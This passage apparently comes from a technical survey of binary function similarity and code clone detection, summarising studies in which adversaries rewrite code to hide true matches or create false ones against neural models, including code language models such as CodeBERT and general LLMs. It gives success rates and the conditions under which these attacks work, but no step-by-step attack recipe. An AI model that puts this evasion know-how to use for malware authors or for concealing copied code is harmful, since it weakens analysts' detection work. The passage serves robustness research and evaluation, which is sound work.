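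Studies also differ in how much the adversary knows about the model. A "white-box" adversary knows everything about it, including its learned parameters. A "grey-box" adversary has partial knowledge, such as which properties of a function the model uses. A "black-box" adversary can't see inside the model but can usually submit as many functions as they like and read the exact scores.

Black-box access is therefore less restrictive than it sounds. An attacker can realistically query a published model or an online service, but not a private tool on an analyst's computer. *Attacking the First-Principle* (2026) studies the harder case in which the attacker cannot query the model at all, and notes that most earlier black-box methods depended on queries.

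### Early tests on three models

In *FuncFooler*, Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested whether an attacker with only black-box access to SAFE, Asm2Vec and jTrans could hide true matches from them. They changed functions from two collections of benchmark programs, with 11,120 and 16,650 functions, and used each changed function to search for its original. Every model ranked the original in its top five 100% of the time before the changes, but only 2.4% to 8.3% of the time afterwards. The changes increased the number of instructions by at most about 12% and slowed the programs by less than 1%.

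The 100% starting point is artificial because each search began with an exact copy of the query in the pool, so any change at all would cause some of the fall. For Asm2Vec, however, the fall depended mainly on how the changes were chosen. When the researchers picked the added instructions at random, under the same size limit, Asm2Vec still found the original in about 90% of searches or more, but it was almost useless when the changes were chosen to mislead it. The study has no such comparison for SAFE and jTrans.

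Functions changed to mislead one model also misled the others roughly half the time. The paper's figures range from 43% to 60%. It is unclear whether these are accuracies or error rates, but the estimate is similar either way.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Binary Similarity Systems*, Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues (2024) tested both aims and all three levels of access. They attacked Gemini, SAFE and GMN, a graph neural network that processes two functions together and looks for matching blocks. They used 500 pairs of functions from six open-source projects. To count as a success, a hidden match had to score below 0.5 against the original function, and a false match had to score above 0.8. The table gives the success rate of the best method for each model.

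| Model | True match hidden | False match created |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 53.9% | 31.6% |
| GMN | 93.8% | 59.7% |
| SAFE | 90.6% | 60.7% |

The 2023 preprint by Capozzi and colleagues reported a false-match figure of 83.4% for SAFE, and some later work may still repeat that figure. The journal version has the lower number.

These results are for single scores, and their effect on a search depends on how unrelated functions score. In this study, unrelated pairs averaged 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.17. If those scores follow a bell curve, about 22% of unrelated functions score above 0.5, so in a pool of 10,000, a true match at 0.5 would be hidden below some 2,200 functions. But about 0.6% of unrelated functions score above 0.8, so a false match that only just succeeded, at 0.8, would rank below about 60 others, and an analyst who reads the top ten would not see it.

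The white-box method, which uses full knowledge of a model, was less effective against all three models than the black-box method. Capozzi and colleagues think this is because the white-box method came from image recognition, where an input can change by tiny amounts, while an instruction is either there or not. This weakness of the white-box method is not a reason to publish a model's parameters, since an adversary who has them can use the black-box method too.

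### Eight models and a random baseline

Capozzi, Tang and colleagues (2024) provide the broadest evidence in *On the Lack of Robustness of Binary Function Similarity Systems*. They tested Gemini, GMN, SAFE, jTrans, Trex, Zeek, PalmTree (a language model for instructions) and BinFinder (a neural network whose designers chose its input features to survive obfuscation). The adversary again had black-box access with unlimited queries.

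The researchers ran 1,000 searches for each aim. The pool contained four builds of every function, from two compilers at O0 and O3. They measured hiding by counting how many of the query's own four builds fell outside the top ten, and false matches by counting how many of the chosen target's four builds entered the top ten. The table gives averages over the eight models for a pool of 128 functions. The first row combines the paper's separate counts for one, two, three and four builds.

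| Changes to the query | Own builds outside the top ten | Target's builds inside the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 7.1% |
| Random | 50.2% | 7.5% |
| Chosen to mislead a different model | 62.1% | 9.5% |
| Chosen to mislead this model | 95.8% | 57.1% |

Random changes on this scale hide half of the true matches. They add almost no false matches, whereas changes chosen to mislead the model raise the false-match rate eightfold. Testing with random changes therefore gives some indication of how a model will perform when someone tries to hide a function, but almost none of how it will perform when someone tries to disguise one function as another.

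The errors also carried over less than they appear to in the third row. Overall, changes meant for other models hid true matches only 12 percentage points more often than random changes did. They hid 83.5% of Zeek's true matches, the highest share for any model, but random changes hid 79.9%. Transfer was clearer for Trex, at 61.6% compared with 31.7% for random changes. False matches hardly transferred to any model.

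The 95.8% depends on very large changes. The original functions had about 100 instructions on average, and the successful changes added roughly 250. In a further test on Gemini, SAFE and jTrans, Capozzi and colleagues penalised large changes at two levels of strictness:

| Penalty for size | Matches hidden | Instructions added | False matches | Instructions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 206 | 52.8% | 145 |
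| Mild | 77.4% | 32 | 27.7% | 19 |
| Strict | 24.6% | 20 | 9.9% | 6 |

The instruction counts are averages over the cases in which all four builds moved as intended. Even with the mild penalty, fairly modest changes made the three models miss most true matches. With the strict penalty, false matches were nearly as rare as with no changes.

A larger pool also made it easier to hide a match and harder to place a false one near the top. With 512 functions instead of 128, the hiding rate rose to 98.3% and the false-match rate fell to 33.8%. With 1,000 functions, the false-match rate was 25.3%. A firmware search covers far more functions, so both effects should be stronger there.

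Changes meant to hide a match usually succeeded against all eight models, at rates from 93.0% for Gemini to 98.3% for SAFE. Success rates for changes meant to create a false match varied much more, from 26.1% for Zeek to 89.0% for BinFinder, even though BinFinder was designed to withstand obfuscation. The researchers observe that the models with the best results on unchanged code, such as GMN, SAFE and Trex, tended to have the lowest recall after the changes. This means little in practice, because every model's recall had dropped to between 0.02 and 0.07.

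FCatalog, the byte-hashing method from EXHIB, held up far better. Its recall in the top ten fell only from 0.69 to 0.60, while the neural models' average fell from 0.86 to 0.04. Capozzi and colleagues suspect that their changes did not affect what FCatalog measures. If so, the result reflects the choice of changes more than the strength of hashing, and other changes could well defeat it. The result also shows how much a measured worst case depends on the search used to find it, since the true worst case is at least as bad and may be worse.

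### Better methods for false matches

In *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues studied whether explanation tools make false matches easier to create. These tools estimate how much each part of an input affects a model's output, and people normally use them to check a model's reasoning. The researchers tested jTrans, SAFE, Gemini and GMN on functions from eight projects compiled in four ways. The attacker knew each model's general type and which features it used, and could make unlimited queries.

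Chen and colleagues report a higher success rate than earlier methods in almost every setting, better transfer between models, and up to a 12.7-fold speed-up in one stage of the work. The comparison slightly favours their method because the method assumes more knowledge of the model than a black-box attack does. Still, false-match rates can evidently go higher than earlier work found.

Uhm and colleagues, who focused on BinShot, report the highest false-match rates. They picked ten target functions from ten programs, including nginx and the compression tool gzip, and tried to make 10,366 unrelated functions match each one. The success rate ranged from 61.1% to 98.3% under the tightest limit on added code, with an average of 79.5%. The average was 99.7% under the loosest limit. Successful changes added only about 15 instructions on average.

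The near-perfect rate applies to an adversary who can see BinShot's similarity scores, as in the experiment. The study's scenario assumes the adversary sees only BinShot's verdicts, which reveal less. The researchers also examined which instructions most influenced BinShot's output. After the changes, the instructions that had previously separated the two functions had less influence.

They then gave the same changed functions to their other five models. Since none of the pairs was homologous, every match was an error.

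| Model | Pairs wrongly matched (average over ten targets) | Worst target |
|---|---|---|
| Trex | 14.1% | 31.7% |
| Asm2Vec | 10.3% | 44.3% |
| Gemini | 3.9% | 23.6% |
| SAFE | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| Genius | 2.7% | 5.8% |

Uhm and colleagues describe the transfer to Trex as strong and attribute it to Trex and BinShot both being Transformers. An error rate of 14% is high for a model that has to search a large pool, but it is far below BinShot's 99.7%. Uhm and colleagues don't report how often these models matched the same pairs before the changes, so the changes may not have caused all of the errors.

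Ten targets are also very few. One function from the compiler gcc accounts for much of Asm2Vec's error rate, which would be 6.6% without it. A different set of ten could easily change how the models rank.

### From a misled score to a misled analyst

None of these studies tested Asteria, HermesSim, CLAP or CEBin. Most of the models they did test date from 2017 to 2022. Newer models are probably vulnerable too, since hiding worked on all eight models in the broadest study despite their very different designs. But the attack success rates could be much lower, and nobody can infer Asteria's rate from Gemini's.

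It is also uncertain whether all the changed code would work. The broadest study altered a representation of each function inside the analysis software. These changes are designed to preserve behaviour, but the study did not rebuild and run the programs to confirm that they do. FuncFooler provides stronger evidence that its changed code works because it compiled the changed programs and measured their speed.

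An analyst's tools may also undo some changes before the code reaches a model. The 2023 preprint says that its authors did not try to disguise the code they added, so a decompiler that removes code that can never run might restore much of the original function. A more careful adversary would presumably try to prevent this, and the published success rates don't show whether that would work.

Hiding a true match is the easier attack, and review is also less likely to catch it, because an analyst who checks the reported matches can spot a false one but will probably never look at a match that was hidden. Review can still miss a false match if a tool automatically sets aside functions that resemble known harmless code. Capozzi and colleagues give the example of a malicious function in firmware that imitates one on an approved list.

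How much the worst case matters also depends on whether anyone wants to mislead the model. Malware authors and people who copy code illegally have a reason to do so. A programmer who copies vulnerable code by accident has no reason to hide it, so average accuracy across compilers is more relevant for vulnerability search, unless someone plants a vulnerable function on purpose.

An adversary has to mislead more than one comparison, since a malware sample's other shared functions can still connect it to its family. The adversary could change all of them, but in the broadest study each changed function took about 26 minutes of computing time, or more than three and a half days for 200 functions processed one after another. That would not stop a determined group with several computers. The analyst also has evidence that these models don't use, such as the program's network traffic, and none of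 the five studies measured whether an analyst would reach the wrong conclusion after a complete investigation.

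## Why functions with few distinctive features are confused

A model can also confuse functions that nobody has altered. Setters, which store a new value in one field of a data structure, are a clear example:

```c
void set_level(struct session *s, int v) { s->level = v; }
void set_count(struct stats *s, int v)   { s->count = v; }
```

One function might set the security level of a network session, while the other updates a performance counter. If each field starts 8 bytes into its structure, an optimising compiler for x64 turns both functions into the same two instructions:

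```
      mov   [rdi+8], esi     ; store v in the field
      ret
```

Ul Haq and Caballero use these two purposes to show that setters can look nearly identical but mean very different things. Here the two functions match exactly, so no model given only the function itself can tell them apart. A method that compares what functions compute may also fail, because both functions store their second argument in memory and the method may not distinguish one memory location from another. In 2019, Ul Haq and Caballero listed comparing small pieces of code as an open challenge.

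### Four properties that often occur together

A function can be hard to match because it is small, has no callees, contains no strings or rare constants, or shares its structure with many other functions. `set_level` has all four properties, but many functions have only some of them.

Take one step of the CRC-32 checksum, which programs use to detect errors in files and network messages:

```c
unsigned crc_step(unsigned c) {
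    return (c & 1) ? (c >> 1) ^ 0xEDB88320 : c >> 1;
}
```

`crc_step` has one line of code, no callees and no strings. But the constant 0xEDB88320 is specific to CRC-32, so any other function containing it is very likely part of the same calculation. A model that keeps constants has a good chance of matching `crc_step` despite its size.

Suppose that `free_session` calls `free` on twelve pointer fields of a structure and clears each pointer. The function has about 24 lines, but many programs contain functions like it, and nothing in the code shows what the fields were for.

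| Function | Size | Callees | Strings or rare constants | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `set_level` | One line | None | None | Very common |
| `crc_step` | One line | None | A rare constant | Unusual |
| `clamp_length` | Seven lines | One | A log message | Common |
| `free_session` | About 24 lines | One, called twelve times | None | Common |
| A video-compression routine | Hundreds of lines | None | None | Unusual |

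Whether a feature is distinctive depends on what the model reads and which other functions are in the search. Asteria discards constants and strings, so it can't use the constant in `crc_step` or the message in `clamp_length`. For a model that does read constants, the CRC-32 constant might identify a single function in a text editor, but a collection of compression libraries could contain dozens of functions that use it.

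Size matters partly because a longer function has more chances to include something rare. Programmers also write the same few small functions over and over again, although many more are possible. With Asteria's 43 labels, there are about two billion different labelled trees of just five nodes (14 shapes, each with 43⁵ ways to assign the labels), though most of them make no sense as code.

Small functions are also very numerous. Yang and colleagues measured 25,569 ASTs from OpenSSL in their 2021 study:

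| AST size | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 nodes | 48.6% |
| 20 to 39 nodes | 16.5% |
| 40 to 79 nodes | 20.3% |
| 80 to 199 nodes | 12.0% |
| 200 nodes or more | 2.6% |

These trees come from four builds of about 6,400 functions, one for each processor type, so roughly 3,100 functions on a single processor have fewer than 20 nodes. With only 19 possible sizes below 20, an average of more than 160 functions share each size. In the 2023 feature test by Yang and colleagues, the number of AST nodes alone had an AUC of 0.956 because two random functions usually differ in size, but matching one of the smallest functions by size still leaves many candidates.

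### Proxy functions

A proxy function does little except pass its arguments to another function. Yang and colleagues say the two main causes of Asteria-Pro's false positives are proxy functions and library calls that compilers replace with their own instructions. They don't report how many false positives each caused.

Their example is a pair of functions, `proxy_C_DigestInit` and `proxy_C_DigestKey`. The names follow PKCS #11, a standard interface to devices that store cryptographic keys. In simplified form, the first function is:

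```c
long proxy_C_DigestInit(long handle, void *arg) {
    struct mapping map;
    long result = map_session_to_real(&handle, &map);
    if (result == 0)
        result = map.funcs->C_DigestInit(handle, arg);
    return result;
}
```

The first function finds the real session behind a handle and, if that works, passes the request on. The second function is the same except that it calls `C_DigestKey`. In the decompiled versions that Yang and colleagues print, each function has 11 lines and the bodies differ only on line 9.

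Asteria has almost nothing to separate these two functions, even though neither is tiny or a leaf. Both trees contain a call, a test, a second call and a return, in that order. The functions differ only in the name of one callee, and Asteria's labels don't include names. The labelled trees should therefore be identical, or nearly so if the decompiler presents the second call slightly differently. The callee term doesn't help either, because both functions make the same number of calls. If the trees are identical, the two functions tie in every search, and chance determines which one ranks first.

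The second call in each proxy goes through a table of function pointers, so the compiled instruction contains only a position in that table, not the callee's name. Asteria-Pro compares callee names where the binary still has them, but Yang and colleagues point out that the real callee of such a call is difficult to confirm.

A model that keeps small numbers could use a function's position in the table, but it would have to account for pointer size. Suppose 20 pointers come before `C_DigestInit`. Its offset is 160 bytes on a 64-bit processor, where a pointer takes 8 bytes, and 80 bytes on a 32-bit one, where a pointer takes 4. On the 32-bit processor, an offset of 160 leads to the function with 40 pointers before it, so a model that matched equal offsets across the two builds would rank the wrong proxy higher.

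Similar proxies also tend to occur together. A library that wraps a large interface may have one proxy for each function in the interface, and all the proxies that take the same number of arguments can have the same tree. An analyst who sees many equally high scores can tell that the match is uncertain, but an analyst whose tool shows only the top result cannot.

### Leaf functions

A leaf function calls no other function, so a model has no callees to compare, and callees are among the best evidence of a match. In the 2023 feature test, the list of callee names had an AUC of 0.963 and was the best of the ten features at balancing keeping true matches with rejecting unrelated functions. Yang and colleagues noticed the problem with leaf functions when they examined true matches that callee-based filters had wrongly rejected.

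Asteria's callee term is always 1 for a pair of leaf functions, so their score depends only on their syntax trees. The callee count can still separate leaf functions from other functions.

Asteria-Pro's final ranking step has the same limit. If the query is a leaf function, the step removes every candidate that has callees and leaves the others in Asteria's original order. This can remove the true match, for example if the compiler added a call to a division helper in the match's build but not in the query's.

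Asteria also treats some functions that call others as leaves, because it ignores callees below a minimum length. For example, a function that only adds the results of two very short functions would have a callee count of zero.

Leaf functions are not necessarily hard to match. Both `crc_step` and the long video-compression routine in the table are leaves, and a model could recognise the first by its constant and the second by its unusual arithmetic. A model has to recognise a leaf function from the function's own code, whereas the only useful evidence for a proxy function is often which function it calls.

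### How much a shared fragment is worth

Two functions that share a rare calculation are more likely to be homologous than two that share a common one. David, Partush and Yahav (2016) used this idea to score similarity in *Statistical Similarity of Binaries*. Their tool, Esh, divides each function into small fragments, compares the fragments by what they compute, and combines the results into a similarity score for the whole functions.

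A fragment, called a strand, is a short chain of instructions that depend on one another. The *ESH Slides*, which accompany the paper, include one from a function with the Heartbleed bug. GCC compiles it to `mov r13, rbx` and `lea rcx, [r13+3]`, while Clang uses `r12` and `rdi` in place of `r13` and `rcx`. Both versions add 3 to the value in `rbx`, so they are equivalent even though their text differs. For each fragment in one function, the method looks for the best match in the other, according to *binary similarity*, an explanatory page from the authors' university, Technion.

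The method then compares two probabilities for each fragment of the query. One is the probability of finding it in the target function, based on the best match there. The other is the probability of finding it in code at large. The score is the sum of the logarithms of their ratios:

score = Σ log(P(fragment in target) / P(fragment in code at large))

Suppose a fragment compares an argument with zero, and half of all functions contain something equivalent. If the target contains a close match, with a probability of 0.95, the fragment adds ln(0.95 / 0.5) = 0.64 to the score. A fragment that combines a value with the CRC-32 constant might appear in only one function in 1,000. An equally close match for that fragment adds ln(0.95 / 0.001) = 6.86, almost 11 times as much.

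A fragment that the target lacks can reduce the score. If the common fragment has a probability of 0.05 in the target and 0.5 in other code, it contributes ln(0.05 / 0.5) = −2.30. If a fragment is equally likely to appear in the target and in other code, the ratio is 1 and the fragment contributes nothing.

The same arithmetic shows why a short, generic function is hard to find in a large pool. Suppose the query has five common fragments and the candidate matches all of them. The total is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, so the evidence favours a true match by a factor of e^3.2, or about 25. If the pool has one true match and 10,000 unrelated functions, the odds for any one candidate start at 1 to 10,000. The five fragments improve them only to about 1 to 400, because hundreds of unrelated functions would match just as well.

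If the query also has the rare fragment, the factor rises to about 23,500, and the odds become better than 2 to 1 in favour of the match. One rare feature therefore raises the odds far more than five common ones. In a search as large as the firmware study by Shi and colleagues, which covered almost 3.7 million functions, the odds would still be only about 1 to 160, and the analyst would need further evidence, such as a string or a second rare fragment.

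Adding the logarithms treats the fragments as independent, which is often wrong. For example, `free_session` repeats the same operation for each of its twelve fields. If one function in 20 contains that operation, counting each repetition separately would add 12 × ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 35, which would look like overwhelming evidence. But a function that releases one field often releases several, so the later repetitions add little evidence. A simple sum can therefore make a long but generic function look distinctive.

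The two proxy functions are another difficult case. They share every fragment except the one that contains the final call, so Esh would give them close total scores against a query. A correct ranking would depend on that one fragment.

Asteria and most other neural models don't calculate this sum, although some tools do give rare features more weight. A neural network can learn something similar from its training pairs, but it can't weight a feature that its input leaves out. Asteria's input, for example, leaves out the constant in `crc_step`.

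### Two different ways to lose a match

When Yang and colleagues examined Diaphora's results by hand, they found that it usually gave the true match a high score, on average only 0.11 below the highest score in the search. But it also gave high scores to many unrelated functions, so the true match ranked far down the list.

A search can also fail because a small change makes up a large part of a short function. The change lowers the true match's similarity to the query, whether or not the pool contains look-alikes. The two builds of `clamp_length` differ by five instructions, which is a relative difference of 0.38 by TikNib's formula. If compilation added five instructions to a 200-instruction function, the difference would be only 0.02.

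The prologue and epilogue, the standard instructions at the start and end of a function, can cause both failures. They make up 5 of the 13 instructions in the unoptimised build of `clamp_length`. The first three prepare the stack, and the last two restore it and return. Other unoptimised functions start and end in much the same way, so two short, unrelated functions can look similar for this reason alone. Ul Haq and Caballero mention a method, EXPOSÉ, that removes these instructions to avoid the problem. When only one of two homologous functions has the full prologue and epilogue, these instructions make the true match look less similar.

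One of Asteria-Pro's filters is also more sensitive to small changes in functions with few callees. If the query has callees but none of their names remain, the filter divides the smaller number of callees by the larger and removes the candidate if the result is below 0.8. Suppose inlining reduces the number of callees by one. A fall from 12 to 11 gives 0.92, so the candidate stays, but a fall from 2 to 1 gives 0.50, so the filter removes the true match. A difference of one is acceptable only if the smaller number is at least four.

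The distinction matters when an analyst lowers the threshold to recover true matches whose scores have fallen. For a function like `free_session`, which has many look-alikes, this mostly adds false matches. For `crc_step`, it may help if the model uses constants, because few unrelated functions should be close to it. `set_level` has many look-alikes, and its true match's score can also fall easily, because even one extra instruction makes the function 50% longer.

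### Results by function size

Few studies directly measure accuracy by function size. Yang and colleagues remark that SAFE was poor at recognising small functions even after they retrained it, but they don't give separate figures for small and large functions. SAFE ranked the true match first in only 0.3% of searches in that test, so it must have failed on most large functions too, and size can't fully explain its poor results.

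Uhm and colleagues report that, in their experiment with the BinShot model, larger functions generally needed more added instructions before BinShot matched them to an unrelated target.

This is expected if a short function contains less evidence to outweigh an addition. But the result covers one model and ten target functions, and the researchers chose the changes to mislead the model. It concerns only false matches, so it doesn't show how much change would hide a true match. It also doesn't measure how often BinShot confuses unmodified short functions.

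Even a complete set of results by size would be hard to interpret, because short functions are also more likely to lack callees, strings and rare constants. A low score for functions under 20 nodes could be due to their size or to any of these missing features. A better test would group functions by size and, within each group, compare those that have a string or a named callee with those that have neither. It would also use the same pool of candidates for every group, since a larger pool makes every search harder.

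### Functions that benchmarks leave out

Most benchmarks can't provide such results because they remove many short functions before testing. Ul Haq and Caballero found that many methods ignore small pieces of code. Some exclude only functions with fewer than five instructions, but TRACY, a search method from 2014, used a threshold of 100 basic blocks.

The limit in the Asteria study was only five AST nodes. In 2023, Yang and colleagues also removed whole programs that existed only to test other software. They reasoned that the functions in these programs are simple, have only a few lines and play no part in the software's normal operation.

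EXHIB, Marcelli and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues all use a lower limit of five basic blocks. Fan and colleagues say this ensures the functions they compare are complex enough.

EXHIB's minimum of five blocks is much stricter than Asteria's minimum of five AST nodes. `histsizesetfn`, the example in the Asteria paper, has 16 nodes but only four blocks on x86 and one on ARM, so it would meet Asteria's minimum but not EXHIB's. Scores from the two kinds of benchmark are therefore not comparable, even with the same processors and pool size.

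The number of blocks is also a poor measure of how much evidence a function contains, because a block can be any length. An encryption routine with 300 instructions and no jumps has only one block and would fall below the limit, while a generic function with 15 instructions could meet it if it has a few short tests.

The limit can remove one build of a function and keep another. `clamp_length` has one more block without optimisation. If another function had four blocks with optimisation and five without, only its unoptimised build would remain in the dataset. The pair would disappear from the test because compilation had changed the CFG, which is the kind of change the test should measure.

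Excluding functions could greatly affect the reported scores. Suppose a model has a Recall@1 of 0.90 on the 32% of functions that Marcelli and colleagues kept. Its Recall@1 across all functions would be 0.32 × 0.90 = 0.29 if it failed on every excluded function, and 0.97 if it succeeded on all of them. The true value for a generic model is probably nearer the lower end, but we can't tell from the reported score alone. Adding the short functions to the pool could also lower the original 0.90, although a short function is unlikely to be a close match for a long one.

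### Identical functions with different names

Researchers usually label test pairs by function name because hundreds of thousands of pairs are too many to check by hand. For Asteria, Yang and colleagues also required both functions to come from the same program, because different programs can use the same name for functions that do different things.

The rule produces wrong labels when programmers copy code. Many GNU programs include copies of helper functions from Gnulib, a shared source library. If `xmalloc` appears in two programs, the rule labels the two copies as unrelated even though they have the same source. The same happens if a programmer copies a function within one program and renames the copy. If a model correctly matches the copies, the test counts the match as a false positive.

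`set_level` and `set_count` come from different source functions, so the label "unrelated" is correct by the definition. But when their compiled code is identical, a model that reads only that code has to give both the same embedding, so training cannot make it separate them as the label requires.

Such pairs also interfere with training. In the penalty described in the first section, suppose the margin is 0.5 and the homologous pair scores 1. If the function treated as unrelated is an exact copy of the homologous one, it also scores 1, and the penalty is 0.5 − 1 + 1 = 0.5. The two scores always change together, so training cannot lower the penalty. A few exact copies probably do little harm. Near-copies may be worse, because the model can reduce the penalty by exaggerating differences that come only from the compiler.

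Identical functions limit the score a model can achieve in a search test. Suppose the pool contains the true match and three functions identical to it, and all four tie for first place. If ties are broken at random, the true match comes first a quarter of the time. For such queries, the best average Recall@1 is 0.25 and the best MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4, or about 0.52. The same three functions would hardly affect an AUC based on thousands of unrelated pairs.

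A small test pool can hide the problem because it may contain no look-alikes. Suppose one function in 2,000 is indistinguishable from the query. A pool of 100 unrelated functions would have only about a 5% chance of containing one, while a pool of 10,000 would contain five on average. The firmware collection in the study by Shi and colleagues would contain about 1,800. Enlarging the pool therefore affects generic functions far more than distinctive ones.

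Fan and colleagues remove pairs with identical contents, which avoids the clearest of these errors and prevents easy matches between exact copies. But this check would miss two copies of a function compiled for x86 and ARM, because their instructions differ, and a rule based on names could still label them as unrelated. It is unclear how many labels in these benchmarks are wrong.

### When exclusion is justified

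It is reasonable to exclude the simplest functions. If a function only returns zero, even an expert can't tell from its code which source function it came from. Including thousands of such functions would add unavoidable errors and obscure real differences between models. Asteria's five-node AST cutoff mainly removes functions like this.

An analyst who groups malware or looks for copied code has little reason to trust a match on a setter. The analyst can apply the benchmark's size limit to the functions under study, which makes the benchmark a fair test of that task. Compilers also inline many short functions, so some of them don't exist as separate functions in an optimised program.

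A lower limit of five basic blocks is harder to defend as a general rule. It removes most functions in a typical dataset, including distinctive ones such as `crc_step`. It also substitutes size for the amount of evidence, so generic functions remain in the test if they are long enough. In vulnerability search, the analyst can't choose the size of the vulnerable function, which may fall below the limit.

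Researchers could keep the strict limit for their main comparison and report the excluded functions separately. For groups of identical functions, they could count any member of the group as correct, so that the model isn't penalized for failing to tell them apart. Without separate results, a high score doesn't show how well the model would find a version of `clamp_length` in which the programmer wrote the wrong limit.

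## How source-code similarity models respond to rewriting

The setters `set_level` and `set_count` compile to identical instructions, but they have different names in source code, which also keeps comments and layout. These details help a model match code, but a programmer can change any of them without changing what the program does. A model that relies on names may then miss a match.

Researchers usually call a similarity model for source code a clone detector, and they call two matching pieces of code clones.

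### Four types of clone

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations*, use the standard division into four types:

- **Type 1:** Only comments, spacing and layout differ.
- **Type 2:** Names, data types or literal values may differ too. `clamp_name` is a Type 2 clone of `clamp_length`.
- **Type 3:** Some statements also differ. For example, one version of `clamp_length` might count the messages that were too long.
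- **Type 4:** The code does the same job in a different way. One CRC-32 function might process each bit in turn, while another looks up results in a table.

Clones need not be homologous. `clamp_length` and `clamp_name` come from different source functions and return different results for an input of 1,000. Type 4 clones may have different authors and share no code, like the contest programs in EXHIB, so finding a clone does not show that code was copied.

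### Learned detectors on rewritten programs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether learned detectors still recognise a program after small rewrites that preserve its behaviour, such as new variable names or a different kind of loop. They used OJClone, a collection of C programs that solve 104 programming problems. TextLSTM processes a program as plain text, ASTNN encodes the syntax tree of each statement, and TBCCD combines the tree with the individual tokens.

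The researchers trained all three on the original programs. They then tested them on 52,000 pairs of a program and its rewritten version, along with 52,000 unrelated pairs. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | Original programs | Random rewrites | Lowest score with any search method | Lowest score after retraining |
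|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextLSTM | 0.991 | 0.882 | 0.502 | 0.941 |
| ASTNN | 0.977 | 0.701 | 0.530 | 0.867 |
| TBCCD | 0.990 | 0.891 | 0.739 | 0.872 |

As with binaries, rewrites chosen by a search did more damage than random ones. The two lowest F1 scores don't match the paper's precision and recall, which would give 0.58 and 0.66, so the published figures may be averages over clones and non-clones. Either way, these two detectors had become almost useless, because calling every pair a clone would give an F1 of 0.67.

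For the last column, the researchers added rewritten programs to the training data. This recovered most of the lost performance and hardly changed the scores on the original programs. But the training and test programs were rewritten using the same 15 kinds of change, so the result doesn't show how the detectors would handle a new kind.

Four older detectors that don't use machine learning found at most 11% of the rewritten clones. Rewriting may not be the cause in every case, because an earlier study measured a recall of only 5% for one of them, Deckard, on the original OJClone programs.

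Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, ran a larger test on 14 detectors, including two they had built. They applied 51 kinds of rewrite together to one program in each pair and left the other unchanged. They chose the rewrites without using the detectors' answers, so the test does not measure the worst case. They also ran 1,165 of the programs before and after rewriting and found no difference in behaviour.

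The next table gives F1 as a percentage, before and after rewriting, for nine of the detectors. GCJ is a set of Java solutions to problems from the Google Code Jam contest. In both datasets, two programs count as clones if they solve the same problem.

| Detector | GCJ | OJClone |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 94.1 → 19.9 | 99.7 → 52.9 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 94.8 → 11.8 | 99.3 → 64.9 |
| ASTNN | 93.0 → 28.8 | 97.2 → 73.8 |
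| xASTNN | 92.9 → 15.7 | 99.3 → 90.4 |
| FA-AST | 99.0 → 43.5 | 94.6 → 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.7 → 68.3 | 85.9 → 83.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2 → 73.2 | 93.9 → 91.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.5 → 57.6 | 96.5 → 82.6 |
| Jev | 99.8 → 91.4 | 93.6 → 92.5 |

CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT are language models for code that the researchers trained further on clone pairs. xASTNN builds on ASTNN, and FA-AST adds control and data flow to the syntax tree. The last four are general models, and the researchers simply asked them whether two pieces of code perform a similar task.

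A high score on the original programs did not reliably predict robustness to rewriting. On OJClone, CodeBERT scored slightly higher than xASTNN before the programs were rewritten and 37 points lower afterward.

On GCJ, the general models lost between 8 and 41 points, while each of the ten trained detectors lost at least 52. The comparison is approximate because the detectors did not all use the same pairs. The contest problems have also been public for years, so the general models may have recognised some from their training data.

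Some detectors clearly rely on names. Xu and colleagues changed only 15 names in one GCJ program. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT had correctly matched the program with 21 others before the change, and matched it with none afterwards. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it is not typical, but changes to names and constants lowered the F1 of every trained detector on every dataset they could test. Reordering existing code usually changed F1 by less than one point.

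Rewriting can also create false matches. GraphCodeBERT compared another GCJ program with 283 unrelated programs and correctly rejected them all. After a rewrite that left every calculated value the same, it accepted 80 of them as matches.

Part of the loss comes from input limits, since rewriting often makes a program longer and CodeBERT cuts off the end. On GCJ, CodeBERT stopped recognising 15.8% of the clones that rewriting had pushed over the limit and 8.8% of comparable clones that stayed within it, so length is not the main problem.

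A better threshold would not fix most of the trained detectors. On GCJ, the AUC of seven of them fell from at least 0.96 to between 0.37 and 0.57, about the level of guessing. Jev's AUC fell only from 0.995 to 0.986.

On OJClone, ASTNN kept an AUC of 0.98, but its F1 was only 77% even at the best possible threshold. Judging from the published scores, only about 7% of the pairs were clones. With so many unrelated pairs, even a low error rate produces many false matches, as in Asteria's firmware search.

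### The labels in BigCloneBench

The study by Xu and colleagues also used BigCloneBench, a large collection of Java methods from real projects. The four general models had F1 scores of only 30% to 55% on it, even before any rewriting. The models may be less capable on this kind of code, but many of the dataset's labels may also be wrong.

People built BigCloneBench by judging whether each method performed a particular task, such as copying a file. Any two methods that perform the same task count as clones, even if one only copies a file and the other does so as a small step in installing a program.

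Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, checked a random sample of 406 BigCloneBench pairs with the least similar code ("weak Type 3" and Type 4) and found that 93% had the wrong label. Researchers use these pairs to test whether a detector recognises similar behaviour. Of 179 papers that used the dataset, 139 used it for this purpose, and the wrong labels threaten their results. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *BigCloneBench considered harmful for machine learning* (2022), had found that 86% of a sample were false positives and called on researchers to stop using the dataset as the ground truth for learned models.

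Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also discuss Yu and colleagues' finding that clones in BigCloneBench tend to use the same names, while unrelated pairs do not. A detector can therefore score well by comparing names, without learning anything about behaviour.

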